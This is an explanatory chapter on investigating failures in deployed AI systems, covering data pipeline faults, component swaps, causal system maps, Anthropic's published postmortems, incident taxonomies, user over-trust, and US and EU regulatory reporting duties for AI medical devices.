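Label errors often concentrate in cases that are hard to read, where they can make a model look weak on a group it actually handles well. In the bone and joint X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, the original labels marked only 60% of the images with degenerative joint disease as abnormal. A model that correctly called the rest abnormal would have seemed to raise false alarms.

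The X-ray tool's 20% miss rate on portable images deserves the same check. Suppose one in ten of the "confirmed" portable cases in the validation study had no collapse, and the tool correctly left 98% of those unflagged. If m is its miss rate on the real cases, then

0.9 × m + 0.1 × 98% = 20%

and m is about 11%. The tool would still do worse on portable images than on fixed ones, but much of the apparent weakness would come from the labels.

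To find out, radiologists would have to read the images again without seeing the tool's output or the original diagnosis. They should re-read the misses, the flagged cases, and a sample of images that the original readers called normal, because re-reading only the misses can lower the failure count but never raise it.

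## Tracing faults in connected systems and human use

A sound model still gives wrong answers when another part of the system sends it the wrong data. Replaying the saved input won't reveal this if the input was already faulty when it was saved.

A fault in a connected system is easy to mistake for random error if it affects a few cases, or for drift if it affects all of them. For example, a normal blood glucose is about 100 in milligrams per decilitre and about 5.5 in millimoles per litre. If one of a hospital's ten analysers switches to millimoles, a model built for milligrams will receive impossibly low values for a tenth of the patients. These patients have only the analyser in common, so their wrong risk scores will seem scattered at random. If all ten analysers switch, the average glucose value drops overnight, which looks like a change in the patients.

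Changed codes and missing data have similar effects. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* gives the example of models trained on older diagnosis codes, which performed worse after new codes arrived during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *DEPLOYR*, researchers tested 12 models for predicting laboratory results by running them on live hospital data without acting on the predictions. The AUROCs were generally several points lower than on historical data. The researchers suspect that some data were unavailable in live use and that they had matched some data fields imperfectly, though the patients may also have changed.

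Retrieval systems can fail without any error message. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, describe a company whose language model answered questions from a store of documents. The software chose documents by converting them and each question into lists of numbers and comparing the lists. A scheduled job then reconverted the documents with a new model, while questions still went through the old one. The average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the software kept returning the usual number of documents. The language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant text for nine days, until a user complained.

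### Matching failures to the change logs

The team first lists every change with its date and puts the failures on the same timeline. The list should cover more than the AI product. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* names preprocessing code, alarm thresholds, software dependencies, batches of laboratory chemicals, analysers and coding practices. The team must also estimate when the failures began, which is usually before the first alarm. On a CUSUM chart, a good estimate is the last time the score was at zero.

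Timing alone is weak evidence that a change caused a failure. If a hospital makes eight changes a month at random times, there is a 42% chance that at least one falls in the two days before any given date. The evidence is much stronger if the same change reached different machines at different times and the failures followed it each time.

This is how researchers explained the jump in the Scottish breast-screening study mentioned earlier. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* used mammograms from five X-ray units of the same make and model. The share of women whom the AI would have recalled for further tests jumped on a different date at each of four units. The researchers looked in the image files, which record the scanner's software version, and found that the jumps coincided with an upgrade:

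| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly recall rate, AI | 8% to 13% | 24% to 39% |
| Monthly recall rate, first human reader | 4% to 7% | 3% to 8% |

A change in the women or in the screening rules would probably have affected all the units at once. The human readers provided another comparison, as they read the same images and their recall rate hardly changed. But the upgrade altered the images in several ways, and the study doesn't identify which differences mattered. The study covers one product at one centre, and the AI ran on stored images, so no woman was recalled because of it.

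Without a clear date, the cause is harder to establish. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 British women. It would have recalled 10.9% of those imaged on a newer scanner model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one from the same manufacturer. The scanner may explain the difference, but the two groups of women may also have differed. When the researchers later ran the AI on new patients at two screening services, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of them, and the researchers had to adjust the AI's threshold after about two weeks. They had set the threshold using images from 2016 but ran this test in 2023, so they could not trace the problem to a single change. Recall rates also varied so much from week to week that Kelly and colleagues warn that drift would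 be hard to detect.

### Swapping one component at a time

To test a suspected component, the team keeps the model fixed, replaces only that component and runs the same cases through both versions of the system.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (2021) uses a swap to separate a change in the data pipeline from a change over time. The researchers had tested a model on historical records from 2019–20 and then ran it live in 2020–21. Both the year and the software that extracted the records differed. They therefore used the old extraction software to collect the 2020–21 records again, which gave them a third result to compare. With invented figures, the calculation looks like this:

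| Extraction software | Period | AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2019–20 | 0.80 | |
| Old | 2020–21 | 0.79 | −0.01 from time |
| Live | 2020–21 | 0.74 | −0.05 from the software |

An investigator who had only the first and last rows might have blamed the whole decline on changing patients and retrained the model.

A swap can also reveal faults before anyone knows which predictions were right. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* describes how researchers moved a model that predicts infections in leukaemia patients to a new record system. They ran the model on the same patients' data from both systems and kept correcting the names and units of the data until the predictions matched.

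Suppose the X-ray hospital had upgraded the software on its portable scanners midway through the month. Of the 30 portable cases, 15 came before the upgrade and 15 after, and six of the eight portable misses came after. If the upgrade made no difference, there would still be an 11% chance that six or more of the eight misses came after it. A better test, if the scanners keep the raw data from each exposure, would be to process all 30 exposures with both versions and run both sets of images through the tool. Any difference in the results must come from the processing, because the patients, the exposures and the model are the same.

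A successful swap doesn't always identify a single faulty part. In the retrieval failure, each model worked on its own but the two were incompatible, so the company could have restored the answers either by reconverting the documents with the old model or by converting the questions with the new one.

Reverting a change on the live system is a similar test, but the cases before and after differ. Improvement after a revert can be misleading, because people usually revert something after an unusually bad period. If the X-ray tool's true miss rate on portable images is still 20%, there is a 76% chance that the next 30 portable cases will include fewer than eight misses. It is better to revert the change on half the scanners and compare them with the rest over the same weeks. The team also has to wait longer when failures are rare. If a fault spoils 0.8% of requests, the team needs about 375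 clean requests after the revert, by the rule of three. These tests require the old version to be available, and *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that laboratories have a rollback plan for every update.

### Causal system maps

In a large company, the people who notice a shift often don't control the part of the system that caused it. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose drawing the system as a set of causal diagrams and following an alert upstream through them. In their invented example, a company predicts which customers will leave, decides which of them to contact, and uses a second model to choose an offer for each. The offer model's team notices that its rankings have shifted.

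The team starts with a map of what each part of the system passes to the next: customer features, predictions, decisions about whom to contact, and offers. It then checks whether each item changed more than its direct causes can explain. If predictions are stable but the company now contacts different customers, the change came from the contact rules, and the team that sets those rules should investigate.

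If the change first appears in the customer features, the team opens a more detailed map of the data pipeline. This map also includes settings and conditions that affect each step, such as the age of the data or the number of records the software failed to read. The team can identify the cause by finding which of these changed. For example, a failed overnight job could leave the features a day out of date.

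If the change already appears in the raw data at the start of the pipeline, the team checks a map of possible outside causes. For example, customers may have used the service less because of an outage, which would explain the shift without any fault in the software. If no known outside cause fits, the procedure ends with "cannot determine", since the cause could still be an internal fault or something missing from the map.

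The calculations can use Shapley values or another attribution method, but the map includes software steps as well as facts about customers. Leest and colleagues have not yet tested the approach on a real or simulated system. It would also need records linking each decision to the exact data behind it, while existing tools usually track whole tables or columns. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the maps as a conceptual notation and notes that tracing data to its source locates a faulty component but does not measure its effect on the model. A team that finds a change this way would still need a swap to learn whether the change caused the failures.

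### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

Two investigations by the AI company Anthropic show how hard it can be to trace a failure when several faults overlap. The accounts are the company's own, and it did not publish the data outsiders would need to check them.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why its Claude language models gave worse answers in August and early September 2025. Anthropic runs the models on three kinds of chip and also offers them through Amazon and Google. It found three bugs in the software that serves the models:

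| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 5 | A routing bug starts sending about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs |
| August 25–26 | Two new deployments introduce a bug that inserts wrong characters and a bug in how the software selects words |
| August 29 | A routine change to how the company spreads requests among servers sends more of them to the wrong ones |
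| August 31 | In the worst hour, the routing bug affects 16% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| September 2 | Engineers undo the change behind the wrong characters |
| September 4 | They fix the routing and undo the word-selection change for the Haiku 3.5 model |
| September 12 | They undo the word-selection change for the Opus 3 model |
| September 18 | The routing fix has reached every platform |

Anthropic reports that early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. As a rough estimate, if misrouted requests were ten times as likely as others to cause a complaint, a bug that misrouted 0.8% of requests would raise total complaints by only 7%. If it misrouted 16%, complaints would rise to 2.4 times their usual number.

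The share of requests is also a poor guide to how many people had a problem. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, had at least one message misrouted during the period. Some had many, because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server. Other users saw nothing unusual, so the reports contradicted each other. On Amazon's platform the misrouted share peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. The company gives no shares for the other two bugs.

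Anthropic's evaluations also missed the faults. The company says the evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Suppose the success rate on a programming test had fallen from 70% to 40% for misrouted requests. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average score would have fallen by about a quarter of a point, while chance alone typically moves the score on 1,000 tasks by about 1.4 points. The company now plans to run evaluations continuously on its live systems. Its privacy rules also hindered the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

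Comparing the dates of complaints and changes helped less than it might have. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but the engineers didn't immediately connect the rise with a routine change. Undoing that change would have returned the misrouted share to about 0.8% without removing the bug, which was more than three weeks old. The date when failures become noticeable may therefore point to whatever made a fault worse rather than to the fault itself.

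The two bugs from late August had distinct symptoms. One, on Google's TPU chips, inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. This bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The word-selection bug was much harder to isolate. In December 2024, engineers had found that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround. The token was dropped because some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens as most probable. In August 2025, the engineers fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast approximate search for the most probable tokens. For some batch sizes, the search returned completely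 wrong results.

The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were enabled. The engineers eventually isolated it with a component swap, running the same short program on different hardware. The program reproduced the fault on TPUs and gave correct results on ordinary processors. They replaced the approximate search with an exact one. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, so it remains unclear whether that model was affected, but they undid the change there as a precaution.

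### Three product changes around an unchanged model

The next investigation concerned changes to the product around the model. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, customers who used its models directly through its programming interface were unaffected. That narrowed the search to the software of Claude Code and two related products, where the company found three causes:

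| Change | Introduced | Undone or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 |
| Old reasoning deleted from sessions that had been idle for an hour, with a bug | March 26 | April 10 |
| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16 | April 20 |

Anthropic began investigating in early March but again found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation. Each change affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. The company doesn't say what share of traffic each change affected. The lower effort setting applied to everyone who kept the default, as most users did, while the deletion bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour.

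The evaluations failed differently for each change. They had detected slightly worse results at medium effort, but the company accepted this in exchange for faster answers. Users disagreed, and the company later called the decision a mistake. The change worked as designed, so a search for malfunctions would not have found it.

The deletion was supposed to happen once, when a user returned to an idle session, but it happened at every later step. Claude kept working but lost the record of why it had made earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The bug also forced the system to reprocess text it would normally have stored, which the company believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. Two complaints that seemed unrelated probably had one cause. Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments, one of which hid it in most sessions,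 made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

The instruction to write briefly had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic released it on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so users could easily have blamed the model. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Because Opus 4.6 had not changed, this suggested that the instruction was the cause. A 3% drop in one of many evaluations could partly be chance, and Anthropic gives no sample sizes, but the change was easy to undo.

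Some users thought the account was incomplete. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that one user found the instruction still in place after the company said it had removed it. Others complained that Claude Code passed tasks to a smaller model more often than they expected, an issue the company's account doesn't address. In an independent analysis of 6,852 session files, Stella Laurenzo found that Claude had come to do less research before editing code. Her findings fit the company's explanation but don't show how much each change contributed.

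InfoQ also argues that one user's workaround confirms the company's diagnosis because it improved the answers. This evidence is weak because the workaround was meant to counter five suspected problems at once, and its success couldn't show which of them was real.

### A taxonomy of 150 incidents

Paul and Nandy, who described the retrieval failure, collected 150 incidents to see where systems with several AI components fail. They took 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymised company reports. Each incident had to involve at least two interacting AI components, have a documented cause, and have affected users or triggered an alert to an engineer. They excluded external problems such as cloud outages unless the system's design had made them worse.

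| Where the failure began | Incidents | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | Outdated or mismatched document index |
| Generation | 31 | Invented answers from poor source text |
| Tools | 29 | A slow tool that holds up other parts |
| Orchestration (the software that coordinates the steps) | 28 | Endless retries |
| Integration | 24 | Data converted to the wrong type |

In 51% of the incidents, every routine health check passed while the output was wrong. These failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The categories can overlap because poor retrieval often causes a bad answer later. An investigator who examined only the answer might classify a retrieval failure as a generation failure.

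The sample can't show how common each kind of failure is. The open-source incidents come mostly from users of two popular toolkits, and the company reports come from a small number of organisations. Paul and Nandy included only failures with a documented cause, so unexplained failures are missing. Unnoticed faults are missing too, so the true share of silent failures and the average time to detect them could both be higher. Two researchers classified the incidents and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement), but only after two rounds of resolving their differences.

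*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) found a similar share of silent failures, 53% of 36 public incidents. This agreement adds little, because the sample was also selected from failures that became known. It also includes the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, which involved an accounting system, not an AI model. The paper is more useful in showing that an outdated document index and an unannounced supplier update can both look to users like a wrong answer from the model, although they need different repairs.

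### Users who trust the output too much or too little

The people who read an AI system's output are also part of the connected system. In 2023, a New York lawyer filed a brief that cited six court cases ChatGPT had invented. The harm required both the model's error and the lawyer's failure to look up the cases. Bajaj attributes the failure to the lack of any check between the model's answer and the court.

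Excessive trust in a tool can also lower its recorded miss rate. Suppose 50 patients at the X-ray hospital have a collapsed lung in a later month, and the tool flags 41 and misses nine. If the radiologists read the unflagged images carefully and find seven of the nine, the hospital will record 7 misses among 48 confirmed cases, or 15%. If they start to assume that unflagged images are normal and find only three, it will record 3 among 44, or 7%. The tool would seem to meet its validated miss rate of 8%, although four more patients would have gone undiagnosed. Having other radiologists re-read a random sample of unflagged images would reveal the problem.

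Staff may also ignore correct alerts. At Michigan, only 12% of the patients flagged by the first Epic sepsis model had sepsis, so a nurse who dismissed every alert would usually have been right. If a patient then deteriorates, the incident report may describe a failure to detect sepsis even though the model gave a warning. To tell an ignored alert from a missed detection, the investigator needs to know when the system produced the alert, when it appeared on a screen, and when someone opened it. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists excessive alerts and frequent overrides among the warning signs to monitor.

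### When a correct alert prevents the predicted event

Treatment can make a correct alert look false, as with the blood-pressure tool described earlier. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would develop septic shock with ordinary care. If doctors give extra treatment to half of those 40 and it prevents shock half the time, 30 will develop shock. If doctors come to trust the model and treat 80% of the 40, only 24 will. The share of alerts that seem correct falls from 30% to 24% because doctors are treating more of the patients who need it.

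The same effect makes tests on old records a poor guide to live use, because nobody acted on the model's alerts in those records. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) points out that real alerts would have changed the data recorded afterwards, including the data that trigger later alerts. A hospital that switches on a tested model may therefore see fewer alerts per patient than it expected, even if nothing is wrong. The number of correct alerts in old records also doesn't show how many events the model would have prevented.

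Monitoring only the patients who received ordinary care can mislead, even though no extra treatment changed their outcomes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*. Doctors tend to give extra treatment to the patients at highest risk, so those who receive only ordinary care are mostly at low risk, and their overall error rate doesn't represent everyone. Feng and colleagues instead compare patients with the same predicted risk and check whether the share who have the event matches the prediction.

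This works if, among patients with the same prediction, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would have become ill without treatment. In the example, if doctors treated 80 of the 100 flagged patients at random, about 8 of the other 20 would develop shock, which is the correct 40%. But doctors notice signs that the model's predictions don't reflect. If the 80 they treated included 36 of the 40 who would have developed shock, only 4 of the other 20 (20%) would develop it.

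Monitoring can still detect a change if this bias stays constant. If the untreated rate is always 20 points too low, a fall from 20% to 10% means the true rate fell from 40% to 30%. But the untreated rate can also fall because doctors change how many patients they treat. Suppose they begin to treat 90 of the 100 flagged patients, including 39 of the 40 who would have developed shock. One of the remaining ten develops shock, so the untreated rate falls to 10% although neither the model nor the patients changed.

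Feng and colleagues cite a study of the sepsis alert system TREWS, in which doctors' responses to alerts depended on their earlier experience with the system. Too much trust in a model also slows detection of its failures. If doctors treat 99 of every 100 flagged patients, the hospital needs 2,000 alerts to collect 20 untreated patients, and a decline in the model could go unnoticed for years.

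## When a wrong output must be reported to regulators

When an X-ray tool misses a collapsed lung, its manufacturer may have to report the miss to regulators long before it knows the cause. If the manufacturer states a miss rate of 8%, some misses are expected, and it is unclear whether one that harms a patient is a malfunction. This distinction has different consequences under US and European rules.

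Suppose that, of the nine patients whose collapsed lungs the tool missed, one waited six hours for a diagnosis and needed emergency treatment to survive. The other eight were unharmed because radiologists read their images soon enough.

### Injuries and malfunctions under US rules

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), a manufacturer has 30 calendar days to tell FDA that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. A device can contribute through malfunction, poor design, inadequate labelling or user error. The manufacturer must therefore report the injured patient's case even if the miss was within the stated 8%. The only exception is if a doctor or other qualified person reasonably concludes that the tool did not contribute, for example because a radiologist had opened the image within minutes.

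If a hospital has reported an event, the manufacturer must also state whether its labelling addresses that type of event. This requirement would make little sense if a warning in the labelling removed the duty to report.

The eight harmless misses are harder to classify. A manufacturer must also report a malfunction that harmed nobody if a repeat would probably contribute to a death or serious injury. The regulation defines a malfunction as a device's failure "to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended", and the specifications include every claim in the labelling. This definition doesn't settle whether a single miss is a malfunction. One miss is consistent with a claim that the tool finds 92% of collapsed lungs, but the tool is intended to flag collapsed lungs and it didn't flag that one.

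If every miss counted as a malfunction, a manufacturer with 20 hospitals and 50 cases a month at each would have to consider about 80 malfunctions a month, even if the tool was working exactly as validated. If only a raised miss rate counts, the manufacturer needs many cases before it can identify a malfunction. Whether a miss rate counts as raised also depends on the labelling. With its mix of scanners, the hospital should expect a miss rate of 14%, which contradicts the label if it states 8% everywhere, but not if it states 5% for fixed scanners and 20% for portable ones.

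Hospitals have narrower duties. They must report a serious injury to the manufacturer within ten working days, and a death to both FDA and the manufacturer. They don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, so the manufacturer may never hear about the eight harmless misses.

A manufacturer that learns of a reportable event must investigate it and evaluate the cause. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the information a manufacturer reasonably knows includes anything it could learn by contacting the hospital or testing the device, so failing to replay the missed image would be hard to justify. If the manufacturer decides not to report an event, it must record its reasons and keep the file for two years or the expected life of the device, whichever is longer. Submitting a report is not an admission that the device was at fault.

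### Serious incidents and trends under EU rules

Under the EU Medical Device Regulation, an incident includes a malfunction, a deterioration in performance, an undesirable side-effect, or inadequate information from the manufacturer. An incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. Manufacturers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if a patient died.

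A European manufacturer could therefore argue that an expected miss is not an incident, even if the patient nearly died. A separate regulation for laboratory tests weakens this argument. It exempts "expected erroneous results" from individual reporting if the manufacturer has documented and quantified them. That exemption would be unnecessary if expected errors were never incidents.

The exemption doesn't cover the X-ray tool, because the tool is not a laboratory test. The equivalent exemption for other devices covers expected side-effects, which usually means unwanted effects of a product on the body, so a missed diagnosis fits it poorly. Expected errors by an AI system that examines blood samples may therefore be exempt from individual reporting, while those by a system that examines X-rays probably are not. The cautious course is to report the injured patient's case and explain that the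 miss may be within the validated rate.

According to the European Commission's *Manufacturer Trend Report Document*, manufacturers must also report trends, meaning any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents and expected side-effects or, for laboratory tests, of expected erroneous results. Advisera's *Trend reporting* reproduces the longer wording of Article 88, under which the manufacturer compares the increase with the foreseeable frequency over a period stated in its technical documentation. The increase must also be able to significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025) explains that for laboratory tests, the manufacturer weighs the risks against the test's stated performance instead of its intended benefits.

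Article 88 comes close to making the validated baseline a legal requirement, but the manufacturer chooses the statistical method and the observation period in its surveillance plan. Different plans give different results for the X-ray hospital's bad month:

| Method in the plan | Result | Statistically significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| One test against the overall 8% | 1.7% chance of nine or more misses | Yes |
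| One test against the rates for each scanner | 26% chance | No |
| Betting test that allows a check at any time | Balance of 12.3, where 20 is an alarm | No |
| One test on all 20 hospitals together | About 30% chance of 85 or more misses, with 80 expected | No |

The last row assumes that the other 19 hospitals had the expected four misses each. Pooling the data gives the manufacturer a larger sample, but it can hide a problem at one hospital.

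For the X-ray tool, the US and EU rules compare as follows:

| Event | US | EU |
|---|---|---|
| A miss contributes to a serious injury | Report within 30 days, even if the miss was expected | Report within 15 days if the miss counts as an incident |
| A miss harms nobody | Report if it was a malfunction likely to cause serious harm next time | Report if it was an incident that might have caused serious harm; otherwise count it toward a trend |
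| Misses become more frequent | No separate trend report, but the rise may reveal a malfunction | Report a significant increase that could affect the balance of benefits and risks |

The US deadline also shortens to five working days if the manufacturer concludes from trend analysis that it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

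The EU AI Act adds a reporting duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the Act defines a serious incident as any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to outcomes such as a death, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

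For medical devices, the reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 73*. The X-ray tool's misses would normally fall under the medical device rules instead. Article 73 might apply if the tool missed far more collapsed lungs in one ethnic group and this amounted to unlawful discrimination.

An AI system that ranks emergency calls by urgency is a better example. If it ranks a heart attack as a minor problem and the caller dies, its provider (the company that supplies it) has a limited time to report:

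| Event | Latest time for a report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

These deadlines are maximums, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) becomes aware of the incident. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link.

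The causal link concerns whether the AI system contributed to the outcome. If the ambulance came late because the system had ranked the call as minor, the link is likely regardless of whether the ranking was an expected error or was caused by distribution shift or faulty data from a connected system. The provider can therefore report before its investigators know the cause of the error.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Replaying the call on a preserved copy would leave the original system unchanged, but retraining the model, changing its threshold or rebuilding a document index on the live system could destroy evidence. The manufacturer of the X-ray tool faces a similar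 restriction under the Medical Device Regulation.

The restriction applies to investigations. The provider has to inform the authorities but doesn't need their permission. A provider that has to stop an immediate danger should save a copy, tell the authorities what it intends to change, and then make the change.

### The new dates and the draft guidance

The EU postponed many of its rules for high-risk AI through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The main obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and essential services, now apply from 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For AI in regulated products, including medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 (Taylor Wessing, *AI-enabled medical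 devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*).

Article 73 is in a different chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists it as applying from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk also apply only from the two later dates. The reporting duty therefore probably has no practical effect until December 2027 for the emergency-call system, or until August 2028 for the X-ray tool.

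The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission released a draft and a reporting template on 26 September (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). It accepted comments until 7 November and planned for the final version to apply from August 2026. Before relying on the draft, a provider should check whether a final text has replaced it.

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the draft wrongly assumes a single AI system causes each incident. Its example is pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit coordination. A provider that examined only its own algorithm might find nothing wrong with it.

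### Short deadlines and slow statistics

The X-ray hospital confirms about 25 collapsed lungs in 15 days. At the 5% significance level, a test for a raised miss rate would require at least five misses among them, and it would detect a doubling from 8% to 16% only 37% of the time. A full month of cases would give a 56% chance of detecting that doubling, and a proper test of the miss rate on portable images would take about eight months.

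A manufacturer that waited for this evidence would miss every deadline for reporting the injured patient's case. It doesn't need to wait, because a duty to report a possible contribution doesn't depend on a raised miss rate. The manufacturer can use the records of the one case to report that the tool failed to flag the image and how long the patient then waited, and it can state that it doesn't yet know whether the miss was expected. Article 73 expressly allows an incomplete first report, and FDA requires a supplementary report when a manufacturer learns something it could not include in the first.

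Statistics matter more for trend reports, for which Article 88 sets no fixed number of days. A manufacturer that chooses an insensitive test can therefore delay a trend report for months without breaking its own plan. A regulator who reviews the plan should ask how many cases the test would need to detect a doubling of the error rate, and how often it would give a false alarm.

Early reporting also fills the public record with expected errors. If one in 20 misses contributed to a serious injury, the manufacturer with 20 hospitals would report about 48 injuries a year from a tool whose miss rate had not changed. Nobody could tell from those reports alone whether the tool was getting worse.

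### Investigation duties inside the quality system

Manufacturers must still deal with the many complaints that never become reports to a regulator. Since February 2026, FDA's quality-system rules for medical devices have incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality standard for device makers. The standard requires a manufacturer to review complaints and other nonconformities, determine their causes, and evaluate whether it needs to act to prevent a recurrence. Corrective action must be proportionate to the problem's effects. A manufacturer that decides not to investigate a complaint must document why.

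These duties don't require the manufacturer of the X-ray tool to open a separate corrective and preventive action (CAPA) for every miss. But "within the 8%" is a poor reason to close a complaint if nobody has checked the current rate or if the misses come mostly from one type of scanner. A better record would give the number of misses and confirmed cases for each scanner, the period covered, and the result that would make the manufacturer reopen the complaint.

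### The draft rules for drug manufacturing

In July 2025, European regulators published a draft of Annex 22, an addition to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice that would cover AI in drug manufacturing. Drapeau (2026) explains in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the draft covers only models that are static (they do not change during use) and deterministic. Under the draft, companies should not use language models or models that keep learning for critical tasks, those that affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. They may use these models for other tasks if qualified staff confirm that each output is suitable.

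Limiting use to deterministic models makes replays easier to interpret but doesn't eliminate expected errors. Drapeau argues that the harder problem with language models is that a company often can't inspect their training data, interpret their confidence scores as the chance of being right, or stop the supplier from changing the model. Varying outputs are a lesser obstacle, in Drapeau's view, because drug makers already control variable processes such as biological tests.

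If the AI agent that checked a batch record against the document for a different strength of the product used a language model to make a decision about product quality, it would probably fall outside the draft's limits. The draft doesn't mention agents, so a company has to classify each one by how it works and what it decides.

For the models it does cover, the draft requires a company to approve acceptance criteria before testing. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, which is hard to show because most companies have never measured the error rate of their human reviewers. The company must also control changes and monitor the inputs for drift. Input monitoring can't detect a concept shift, so the company would also need to compare some outputs with correct answers.

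The exclusion of language models may not last. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather advice on safeguards that might allow language models to be used. As of 11 August 2026, the annex was still a draft, and the agency's inspectors planned to send the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of the year.

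The FDA is already enforcing existing duties when companies use AI. In April 2026 it sent a warning letter to a drug maker that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality staff.

### What recall and injury records leave out

Public records might seem a good place to find out how often AI devices fail because of drift. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, examined 162 US recalls in a group of 878 AI devices and counted the causes that FDA's database gave:

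| Recorded cause | Recalls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software design | 68 | 42% |
| Still under investigation by the company | 37 | 23% |
| Device design | 13 | 8% |
| Process design | 11 | 7% |
| Process control | 11 | 7% |
| All others | 22 | 14% |

Software design accounted for only 7% of recalls among the much larger group of devices cleared by the same route. This low share is unsurprising because many of those devices contain no software. Among software-related devices the share was 32%, but the researchers found some of those recalls by searching for the word "software" in the recorded cause, which would raise the share.

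There is no category for distribution shift. A manufacturer that recalled a tool because new scanners had raised its error rate might choose "software design", "device design" or "other". "Software design" would also include an ordinary programming error. Chen and colleagues link the design problems to algorithms that keep learning from new data, but they can't test this with the recorded causes. They acknowledge that the databases lack information on performance drift.

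Recalls are also a poor measure of how often devices fail. A company recalls a product after it notices a problem and decides to act, so gradual declines that nobody detects never enter the data. A recall count doesn't show how many patients each device was used on before and after its performance changed.

Reports of injuries and malfunctions should reveal problems earlier, but many contain too little information. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, November 2026) describes a study in The BMJ of summary reports, in which manufacturers combine many events. FDA said it had ended its main programme for such reports in 2019 but continued to allow them through exemptions it did not make public. In the study, 57% of the summary reports described an event without identifying a problem with the device or its use, and 38% listed the device problem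 as "insufficient information". In 11%, manufacturers wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

The study covers medical devices in general, so its percentages may not hold for AI products. But to attribute a missed diagnosis to drift, an investigator needs more detail than most devices require, including the software version, the input and the correct answer. Even complete reports would not include the number of successful uses, as with the TruDi surgical system, and people can report a missed diagnosis only if they discover it.

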